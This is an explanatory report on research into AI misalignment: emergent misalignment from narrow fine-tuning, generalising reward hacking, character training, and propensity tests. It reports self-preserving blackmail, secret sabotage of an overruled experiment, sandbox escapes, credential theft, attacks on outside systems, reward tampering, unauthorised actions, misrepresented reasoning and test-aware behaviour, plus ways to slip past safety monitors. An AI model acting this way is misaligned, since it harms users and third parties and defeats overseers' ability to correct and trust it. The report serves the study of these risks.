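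These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the agents were small networks that had no information about what a designer might want from a coin. The experiments established that correct scoring throughout training does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal, even when its skills carry over well to new settings.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models know a lot about what people want, yet a small amount of extra training can still change how they behave. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples that contained only insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told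 users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

The fine-tuning may have caused bad answers by damaging the model's abilities. Domingues and colleagues designed a benchmark to distinguish lost ability from changed behaviour. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models (which anyone can download) on each of thirteen datasets, and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers in place of the bad ones.

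Their measure compares the rate of bad behaviour before fine-tuning, r, with the rate afterwards, r′:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model whose rate rises from 10% to 55% scores 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, because it has moved half of the way from where it started to the worst possible rate. The control models scored close to zero, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in itself explains the effect. The other models varied widely:

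| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour (Δ) | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
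| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Ability here is the average result on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B show the separation well, since their behaviour got clearly worse while their test results barely moved. Ministral is a poor example because its behaviour and ability both declined a lot, and some of its bad answers may just be wrong answers. However, the last column shows that most of the models gave less coherent open-ended answers, even where their test results held up, and the behaviour scores cover only the coherent answers. So the fine-tuning did some damage, but not enough of the kind that would explain the change in behaviour.

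The shifts were not clearly related to model size. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may not mean much, because the fine-tuning method reached only part of that model's unusual architecture.

The original method, training on insecure code, is also less reliable than its fame suggests. On the eight questions that most studies have borrowed from Betley and colleagues, insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of zero across these eight models, while incorrect financial advice produced 18%. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code has the effect only in coding variants. But insecure code still increased discrimination in Domingues and colleagues' wider test, with a Δ of 0.18, which the eight questions did not detect.

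A model that learns to write bad code, or to give bad financial advice, can become worse in general. Soligo (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, partly explains why. A model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow subject, but this took an extra penalty for departing from the original model's outputs. General misbehaviour fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbance. As in CoinRun, the data are consistent with both a narrow lesson and a broad one, and the broad one is easier to learn. The starting model also matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to partly predict how badly it would answer them afterwards.

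Screening training data for harmful content, as developers do, does not remove the risk of misalignment. In a stress test, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, had a Claude model write data that passed a safety monitor and still made a small research model misaligned, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The Claude model could make as many attempts to pass the monitor as it needed, so the result is weak evidence of how often such data would turn up by accident.

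### Reward hacking that spreads

Reward hacking can arise in ordinary reinforcement learning whenever a task has a loophole, so it is a more realistic worry than training on malicious code, which few companies would do deliberately. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested this with four games that each contained a flaw, and found that models often learned to exploit the flaw without being told to.

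*Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on examples of low-stakes cheating, after filtering out conversations with harmful advice. One resulting model tried to win by hacking in 94% of chess games, even when nobody suggested it. It had become much more willing to cheat but less able to. When the researchers explicitly told models to hack, the success rate was 27% before the fine-tuning and 8% afterwards. A control model trained on honest examples lost skill in a similar way, probably because the examples were all single exchanges and a chess game has many moves. The model trained on cheating also misbehaved in ways unrelated to cheating.

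In a related experiment, *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that cheating spread further in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. A comparison of two models is weak evidence, but it suggests that models that learn better may also pick up bad habits more readily.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became misaligned more broadly. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that when the Anthropic researchers gave the model real safety-research code to work on, it attempted sabotage.

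In a larger follow-up at Anthropic, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a Claude Opus model on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew were open to reward hacking. An environment is a task together with the software that runs and scores it. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the same model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

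In September 2026 Anthropic tested this variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in a simplified simulation of that July's attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI agents broke into the platform for sharing AI models. The model had to complete a capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise in which the agent must retrieve hidden data from a practice target. It had no honest way to do this, and under its instructions, exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. It could reach the data only by taking over a server inside the exercise, uploading a malicious dataset to the simulated Hugging Face, and using the access token this exposed to read a private dataset.

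The variant attacked Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. Anthropic had made the necessary exploits deliberately simple so that the test would measure willingness to attack, not hacking skill. The uncertainty range for the 38% is roughly 26% to 52%, about what 50 runs would give. If each production model also had 50 runs, zero attacks would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Even so, chance does not plausibly explain a gap this large.

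The variant appeared aligned when there was no visible grader or no high-scoring way to misbehave. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. It seems to have learned to do whatever would satisfy the grader. Its misconduct would have been hard to detect by testing it only in ordinary conversation.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward *seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts accordingly. For example, a model is seeking reward without hacking it if it considers faking its test results, decides that a grader would probably notice, and does the work properly. OpenAI notes that training versions of several leading models reason explicitly, unprompted, about what their grader will reward, though such reasoning alone doesn't show that a model would misbehave to get the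 reward.

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses incentives to explain why training might teach this. Suppose that finishing a task earns 10 points, and that an agent finishes 20% of the time if it follows the safety rules and 90% of the time if it breaks them. A monitor catches 30% of the violations and deducts 20 points for each. Following the rules then earns 2 points on average, and breaking them earns 9 − 6 = 3, so training reinforces the violation. If the monitor catches 40%, breaking the rules earns only 1 point and training favours compliance. But if the agent learns to hide its violations until the monitor catches just 10%, breaking the rules earns 7 points, so the agent's growing skill makes its behaviour worse. This argument is about what training rewards, and whether a given model learns to break the rules has to be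 tested.

### Training for better behaviour

Training can also improve a model's character. Anthropic builds what it calls alignment environments, some of which are ordinary tasks altered so that a legitimate obstacle makes them impossible. To discourage overreach, these tasks reward the model only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle.

To see what these environments do, Anthropic took a saved copy of its model Claude Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued the training in two ways. It then tested the results for biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively so that it favours continuing the chosen course. An agent might, for instance, explain away signs that the company it is attacking is real. Another model graded the behaviour from 1 (best) to 10:

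| Version of Mythos 5 | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Midway through reinforcement learning | 5.2 | 6 |
| Final version | 4.1 | 4 |
| Version with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |

Both branches improved on their common starting point, but the one with more alignment environments improved about twice as much. Anthropic designed the test simulations to provoke biased reasoning, so the scores are useful for comparing versions but not for estimating how often biased reasoning occurs in everyday use.

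Other experiments have tried to train character more directly. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open method for what AI companies call character training, which shapes an assistant's persona. Their method gives the model written principles and trains it on text in which it reflects on its own character. They found that this changed the persona more effectively than written instructions or direct manipulation of the model's internal activity. To check that the change went beyond tone, they made the models choose between options and examined their choices.

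*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied changes to a much earlier stage, the initial training on large amounts of text. Adding more documents about AI systems that behave well reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misbehaving AI made misbehaviour notably more common. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

Anthropic trained a model on a small set of conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. None of the conversations required the model to act as an agent, but its rate of "agentic misalignment", or harmful action by an agent working on its own, fell to zero in the company's tests. This looks like the reverse of emergent misalignment, with a narrow set of good examples improving behaviour well outside its subject. The result is limited to one set of tests, and the company's Alignment Science Blog describes later simulations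 in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code and helped with fraud.

Training a model to behave better could make it less capable, and *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* checks for this. In this Anthropic study, AI agents devised training methods against ten common failures, including deception and flattery. The methods improved results on safety tests while preserving general capability, and the best one also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Anthropic cautions that the training may have damaged abilities the study did not measure. The study also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers would normally make such a model more capable.

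Training may hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. Qureshi, summarising the interview with Evans, describes a model trained on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. It behaved well in general but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the question had nothing to do with food. Mixing good data with the bad, or fine-tuning the model again on good examples, made models look almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often returned when a prompt resembled the original training data.

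The same problem affects "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that they want it to cheat, so that it treats cheating as following instructions. Anthropic found that a model trained on cheating in this way did not learn to cheat when nobody asked it to. In Evans's experiments, prompts that gave a similarly innocent explanation for the bad behaviour also sometimes concealed it. Baum similarly worries that a model that can recognise alignment environments might learn to respect limits only there. The drop in biased reasoning is some evidence against this, since it appeared in scenarios outside the training, but those scenarios were also artificial.

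### From deliberate training to ordinary training

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the training to see its effect. The results can therefore show that behaviour and ability can change separately, but not how often they do so when a model is built in the normal way. Nobody knows what share of ordinary training runs contain enough loopholes to matter. Qi and colleagues regard their 80 flawed environments as a plausible stand-in for a real training run at a company that had made little effort to prevent reward hacking. Anthropic does make that effort, and its production models did not attack in the simulation.

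Anthropic's training records give some evidence of what happens when nobody is trying to produce bad behaviour. An automatic classifier flagged mild biased reasoning in 1.7% to 4.1% of training episodes for five Claude models. Most of it was minor, such as a model deciding that the tests wouldn't check something. The share stayed flat or fell as training went on, so the training environments did not seem to reinforce it. Mythos 5 later showed severe biased reasoning in a real incident, and the company could not find a single cause for it.

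It did find one decision that probably contributed. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with a few early alignment environments and another without them. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving the environments out a mistake. The second version also had a penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the environments. Still, a choice made largely for usability during ordinary product development seems to have made a model's character worse, and the tests used at the time did not show how much.

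## Tests that give agents a chance to overstep

Anthropic's tests gave little warning of how badly Mythos 5 could behave. One reason is that the company had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and seemed partly real and partly simulated. Testers can find a tendency only by creating the conditions that bring it out.

In a capability test, researchers ask an agent to do something difficult, such as breaking into a well-defended practice server, and help it to do its best. A single clean success shows that the agent can do it. In a propensity test, researchers make a harmful act easy and give the agent an ordinary reason to do it, without asking for it, then count how often the agent does it. The act must be easy because an incompetent agent would otherwise get the same score as a principled one.

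Most propensity tests obstruct an agent's task and leave open a shortcut that crosses a boundary. Suppose researchers ask an agent to restore a test database from a backup file that turns out to be damaged. The only good copy is on the live server, which the agent can log in to but has been told not to access. A well-behaved agent will report that it can't finish the job. Researchers can also leave a slow but legitimate route open, which weakens the temptation but shows that any overreach was avoidable. Such tests can also come about by accident. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a test of hacking skill so that it was impossible to solve, and saw how far the model would go to cheat.

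A propensity test estimates the chance that an agent takes a harmful act when it has the opportunity, which is p in the accounting formula for expected harm. It can't estimate N, the number of such opportunities, because the researchers create one in every run. If an agent oversteps in 80% of obstructed tasks, but only one task in 1,000 is obstructed in that way, it will overstep in about eight tasks out of 10,000.

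Models' answers about what they would do are a poor guide to their behaviour, though asking takes less effort than testing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had seven models continue, in a simulation, the record of a real incident at AISI in which Mythos 5 had attacked an outsider. Six of them often carried on with the attack in circumstances where, if asked directly, they said it would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the target was a real person, the mismatch was clear in three models.

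### From blackmail to sabotage

The best-known early example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Simon Willison's post on it describes a test in which a model reads company emails implying that it will soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Anthropic tested 16 models, and the highest blackmail rate was 96% (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). The company knew of no such case in real use at the time and thought these exact scenes were unlikely ever to occur, but it wanted early warning of what models might do with more autonomy.

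Recent models do much better in these scenes. *From 8B to Frontier* describes a rerun with 22 models from nine developers, which suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic had largely removed the behaviour from models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Changing the scenario exposed new problems. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) invented a range of workplace scenarios, looked for ones in which a model did something alarming, and ran each of those 20 times with every model. In one, the agent is a research assistant at an AI company, and its superiors have overruled its objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once.

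Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11 and GPT-5.5 in seven, but they told the team. This is still overreach, though far milder than blackmail. In the rerun, all three had largely stopped misbehaving in the 2025 scenes, so a good result in one scene is weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

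In a different scene, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to help him hide from investors a payment to himself. GPT-5.5 did most of what he asked in one run and refused to send a misleading notice in another. In a third, it helped him, then warned the investors after he had told it to stop acting. The last two runs show that it could recognise the fraud, so a simple lack of ability probably doesn't explain why it helped in the first.

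These rates are rough because each model had only 20 runs. Eleven cases of secret sabotage in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 34% and 74%. The researchers also developed the scene mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody has found a version of the scene in which it would commit sabotage.

### Hacking exercises with no permitted solution

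In September 2026, Anthropic published simulations modelled on incidents in which Claude models had entered real companies' systems. A language model acting as an "auditor" ran each simulation and provided the agent's surroundings, including a simulated internet.

One scenario was a capture-the-flag hacking task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the agent committed at least one severely harmful act, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In the other scenario, the agent had ordinary work in software engineering, data engineering or computer operations, but could not finish it without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox.

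| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful act (capture the flag) | Runs with an attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the capture-the-flag task. Anthropic also calls it the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 is higher on the company's own chart, at 70%. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary during ordinary coding work in the runs on the chart, though Anthropic writes "almost never". Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable model it compared, so high ability did not bring a high rate of overreach here. Yet in the capture-the-flag task, an exercise about attacking computers, it committed a severely harmful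 act in a third of runs, more often than five of the other seven models.

If each figure in the first column comes from 150 runs, the gap between Opus 5 (31%) and Mythos 5.1 (33%) could easily be due to chance, but the gap between either of them and Mythos 5 is probably too large to be.

The absolute rates are probably too high, because the auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour and could adapt the scene to the agent, which a fixed environment would not do. Anthropic also has reservations about the exact ranking of the models, because the results depend on details of how the auditor works. And it doesn't know how often impossible tasks with unclear authorisation arise in real use.

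As a partial check, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent takes over a hacking exercise after several failed attempts, and counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 did not do so in any run.

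Both teams therefore found Mythos 5 far worse than the other Claude models they tested, but their results for those other models differ widely. Opus 5's rate, for example, was 31% in one study and 1% in the other. Some of the gap comes from what each team counted. Anthropic included acts such as faking an identity, while the AISI figure covers only the last of five stages of an attack. Each study also tested the models in a particular set of scenes, so its rates don't show how often a model misbehaves in general.

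The zeros also reflect different reasons for holding back. In their reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly cited the limits of the task or the harm to others, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. So the test had not fully separated willingness from ability, and GPT-5.5 might behave worse if the attack were easier.

### Rules in everyday office work

Few agents take part in hacking exercises, but many have more access than their work requires. One reason, according to *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), is that companies grant permissions by role, and roles change slowly, while an agent's assignments may change every hour. Whether the agent stays within the scope of its assignment then depends largely on its own behaviour. Three benchmarks from late 2026 test that behaviour with ordinary tasks.

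*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) expands 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks. In one example of the problem, a woman asks an agent which emails she could delete, and it deletes some itself. Every task leaves the agent a legitimate way to proceed, and the agent can ask a simulated user for guidance. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 on every task, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three versions of the software that surrounds the model.

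The agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate was almost the same among completed tasks (19.1%), and finishing tasks did not correlate with avoiding unauthorised actions across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and software. Overall, the rate was also about the same with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high (19.1%).

In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions for them to find (17.6%). Developers have worked hard to make agents resist attackers, which may explain the gap, but the study did not test this. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach, since a more cautious agent may both ask more and overstep less.

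The study could have missed some overreach, because a run counted only if the agent took an unauthorised action that the researchers had listed for that task. The tasks were also limited to five minutes.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents tasks that they cannot legitimately finish. Its 97 scenarios are set in seven fictional organisations, with staff directories, internal documents and chat, and in each scenario the goal conflicts with a rule. For example, an agent might have to send a batch of payments when one lacks a required second signature. The user has left and the approver is away, so the agent must either break the rule or leave the task unfinished and report that.

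The researchers placed the same rule either in the user's instructions or in an internal document that the task pointed to. In some runs they also told the agent to see the job through, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. These are the average violation rates for 12 open-weight models:

| Where the rule appears | Without pressure to finish | With pressure to finish |
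|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of the cases where agents broke a documented rule under pressure, the rule had appeared on their screen before they first used a work tool. In a sample of these runs, 89% of the agents had written the rule down in their reasoning before acting. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their justification. Ignorance of the rules therefore explains very little of this overreach, and improving a model's ability to read documents would not necessarily make it more likely to follow them.

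A model can look like the most careful in one test and the least careful in another. When the rule was in a document and the model was under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of tasks and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Yet in the study by Zhang and colleagues, GLM 5.3 had the highest rate of any combination, 26.6%. The model may be good at obeying written rules but poor at inferring limits from a request.

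Each of the 648 tasks in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) can be completed by a legitimate but laborious route, and each also offers a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact details it needs, but could improve the draft by searching a manager's mailbox. Of the 13 models tested, the six that completed at least 90% of tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of tasks and overstepped in 57% of runs. It finished the task without overstepping in only 40% of runs.

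Overreach was avoidable on most tasks, since for 86% of those the researchers analysed, at least one model completed the task without it. The weaker models overstepped less, but often because they did little at all. Llama 4 Maverick overreached least, in 3% of runs, but it completed only 27% of tasks.

Cao and colleagues chose their tasks in a way that raises these rates. They ran each task four times on each of two models and normally kept it only if overstepping occurred in at least two of the eight runs. Those two models then had the highest rates in their families in the main test, as one would expect if the selection favoured tasks on which they tend to overstep. In a human check of 20 tasks, the legitimate route was judged workable in only 70%. The researchers call the benchmark a stress test and say it doesn't estimate how common overreach is in ordinary use.

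### When the agent suspects a test

An agent may behave worse or better if it works out that the test scenario is artificial. It may see no harm in attacking people and computers it thinks are fake, or it may behave more carefully because it thinks someone is judging its conduct.

Both effects complicate the hacking simulations. In every run where a Claude model committed a severely harmful act, it had concluded that the scene was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The scenes were in fact simulated, and some of the clues were fair, such as messages from "humans" that read as if a language model had written them.

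That excuses the models only if they can reliably tell a simulation from reality. In the incidents behind these tests, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model has said the scene isn't real. Their results for GPT-6 Astra are still hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it said that the results of its commands were fabricated.

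The good results are harder to interpret because the models may have suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the AISI runs. Later Claude models behaved much better but also raised this possibility far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say whether those models have better character or are just better at spotting this kind of test.

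Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test but oversteps half the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, researchers will see it overstep in 0.04 × 0.5 = 2% of runs, even though it would overstep half the time in real work that raised no suspicion.

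A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic looks for signs in a model's internal activity that awareness of a test has shaped a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by the forum user cheema (2026), reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for its effect.

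In the sabotage scene, suspicion of being tested made little visible difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion and four of the eight in which it didn't. These numbers are too small to rule out an effect, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

When METR assessed agents inside four AI companies, it relied more on incidents the companies had reported, publicly or privately, and on cases of agents cheating in its own evaluations than on propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misconduct, to which it gave little weight. It concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded the limits set for them to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. Real events therefore support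 the tests built around an obstructed task more than those in which a model schemes to avoid replacement.

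## Whether behaviour improves as models grow more capable

Some of the most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, did well in some of the tests where the task was obstructed. Further progress may therefore remove most of the harm that capable agents do.

There are good reasons to expect behaviour to improve as models grow more capable. A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes and understands requests better. It is also more likely to find a legitimate way past an obstacle, which leaves it less reason to use a forbidden one. If capability and good behaviour usually rise together, the warning that capability does not guarantee good behaviour matters less in practice.

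### Scores across successive models

Anthropic ran its test for biased reasoning on eleven of its models, in 12 simulated scenarios with five runs each. Lower scores are better, and these are approximate readings from the company's chart:

| Claude model | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 5 to 7 | up to 5.9 |
| Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | 5 | 4.5 to 4.7 |
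| Mythos Preview | 1 | 2.4 |
| Mythos 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 | 1.6 |

The newest models scored far better on biased reasoning than the oldest, though Mythos 5 did worse than the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic was not closely tracking biased reasoning when it trained these models, so the improvement was largely a by-product of other changes. Scores also improved within a single training run, from an average of about 4.4 for a copy of Opus 5 early in its reinforcement learning to 1.7 for the final model (lower is better).

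The comparison may make the newest models look better than they are, because Anthropic built scenarios that elicited biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other models already in use. A new model with different weaknesses could score well on all 12 scenarios.

A later test had similar results. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how often models in a deliberately weakened sandbox used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain the drop, since *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding security flaws. But Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly, so almost any successor would seem well behaved by comparison.

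The most detailed evidence comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026. A system card is the report on tests and risks that accompanies a new model. One test put the model partway through a difficult task in a simulated live system, under time pressure and with nobody to ask. Graders checked whether it took unauthorised destructive action or gave up without looking properly for a safe solution. Mythos Preview did the first in 0.3% of cases and the second in another 0.5%, a significant improvement on all earlier models on both measures. If the model had only become more timid, it would have given up more often while taking fewer destructive actions.

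Mythos Preview also beat Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on every measure in a set of more than 100 coding tasks. It consistently read files before editing them, tried changes out before applying them and checked the results before reporting that it was done, all of which directly prevent mistakes. In a broader audit of about 2,300 simulated sessions, deceptive behaviour and cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model were both less than half as common as with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not refuse harmless requests more often.

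Anthropic also compared an early version of Mythos Preview with other developers' models, using its public auditing tool Petri and graders from three companies. Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top on the safety measures.

### Where newer models did worse

Other results showed the opposite. Outside testers gave models a record in which the models appeared to have already begun undermining a piece of AI safety research, and let them continue. Opus 4.6 carried on with the sabotage in 3% of cases, an early version of Mythos Preview in 12% and a later version in 7%. When Mythos Preview carried on, its output misrepresented its reasoning in 65% of those cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. Neither version of Mythos Preview started such sabotage unprompted, so the weakness may seldom matter in practice.

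Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had an early version of Mythos Preview run a simulated vending-machine business against two older Claude models. The instructions included a warning that only the most profitable agent would keep operating. Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent customer, then threatened to cut off its supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. Neither of the older models did anything similar, though Andon Labs had already found them more aggressive than their predecessors.

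One kind of overreach has become more common in OpenAI's newer models. In the hacking scenarios written by Järviniemi and colleagues, each newer model attacked outsiders more often than the one before. Greater ability may explain part of this. GPT-5.5's stated reasons for not attacking were mostly practical obstacles, and a stronger model can overcome more of them.

A model can behave best in one situation and among the worst in a very similar one. Anthropic restarted the records of three real incidents just before a harmful step and let different models take the next turn. In the record of Mythos 5's attack, Opus 5 held back every time. In a record from an unreleased research model, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85% of the time. The models were continuing actions that another model had begun, which may have affected them differently.

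The tests available before a release can also miss a decline. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it reported substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than with Opus 4.7. It then rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, but in the later capture-the-flag simulations, Mythos 5 did severe harm about twice as often.

### The mountain guide

Even if behaviour improves with every release, the total harm can grow. The Mythos Preview system card describes the model as Anthropic's best-aligned so far by a significant margin, but also as probably its greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic explains this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to the most dangerous parts of the mountain.

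Anthropic gave three reasons why greater ability raises the risk, and each affects the accounting formula for expected harm, N × p × (1 − b) × s:

- A more capable model can do more damage when it acts on a bad intention or a dangerous misunderstanding, so s rises.
- It often solves problems in ways that users find hard to follow, which makes casual checks less effective and lowers b.
- People can usually trust it with more independence and wider access, so N and s rise, and they tend to supervise it less, so b falls again.

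Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the same model separately estimated the chance that the model would attempt something harmful and the chance that an attempt would succeed. The report concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though both the model's behaviour and the company's monitoring had improved.

Some evidence for this comes from Anthropic's own offices, where staff gave Mythos Preview more access than earlier models and checked on it less often. The company observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped everyone's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. If the model had only had access to one person's laptop, the mistake would have affected only that person's work. Anthropic attributed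 the increase in incidents mainly to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to somewhat worse behaviour in the earlier versions.

The table below puts invented numbers on the argument. The newer model's rate of harmful acts is a tenth of the older one's.

| Illustrative case | Occasions per year (N) | Rate (p) | Share stopped (b) | Damage per act (s) | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
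| Older model | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Newer model, same work | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | $5,000 | $500 |
| Newer model, more work with higher stakes | 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| The same work with looser supervision | 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | $20,000 | $20,000 |

A tenfold drop in the rate reduces total harm only if the other terms together grow less than tenfold. In the third row they grow twentyfold, so total harm doubles, even though the harm per occasion falls from 50 cents to 20 cents. A company could therefore correctly report that each job has become safer while a regulator correctly reports that total losses have grown.

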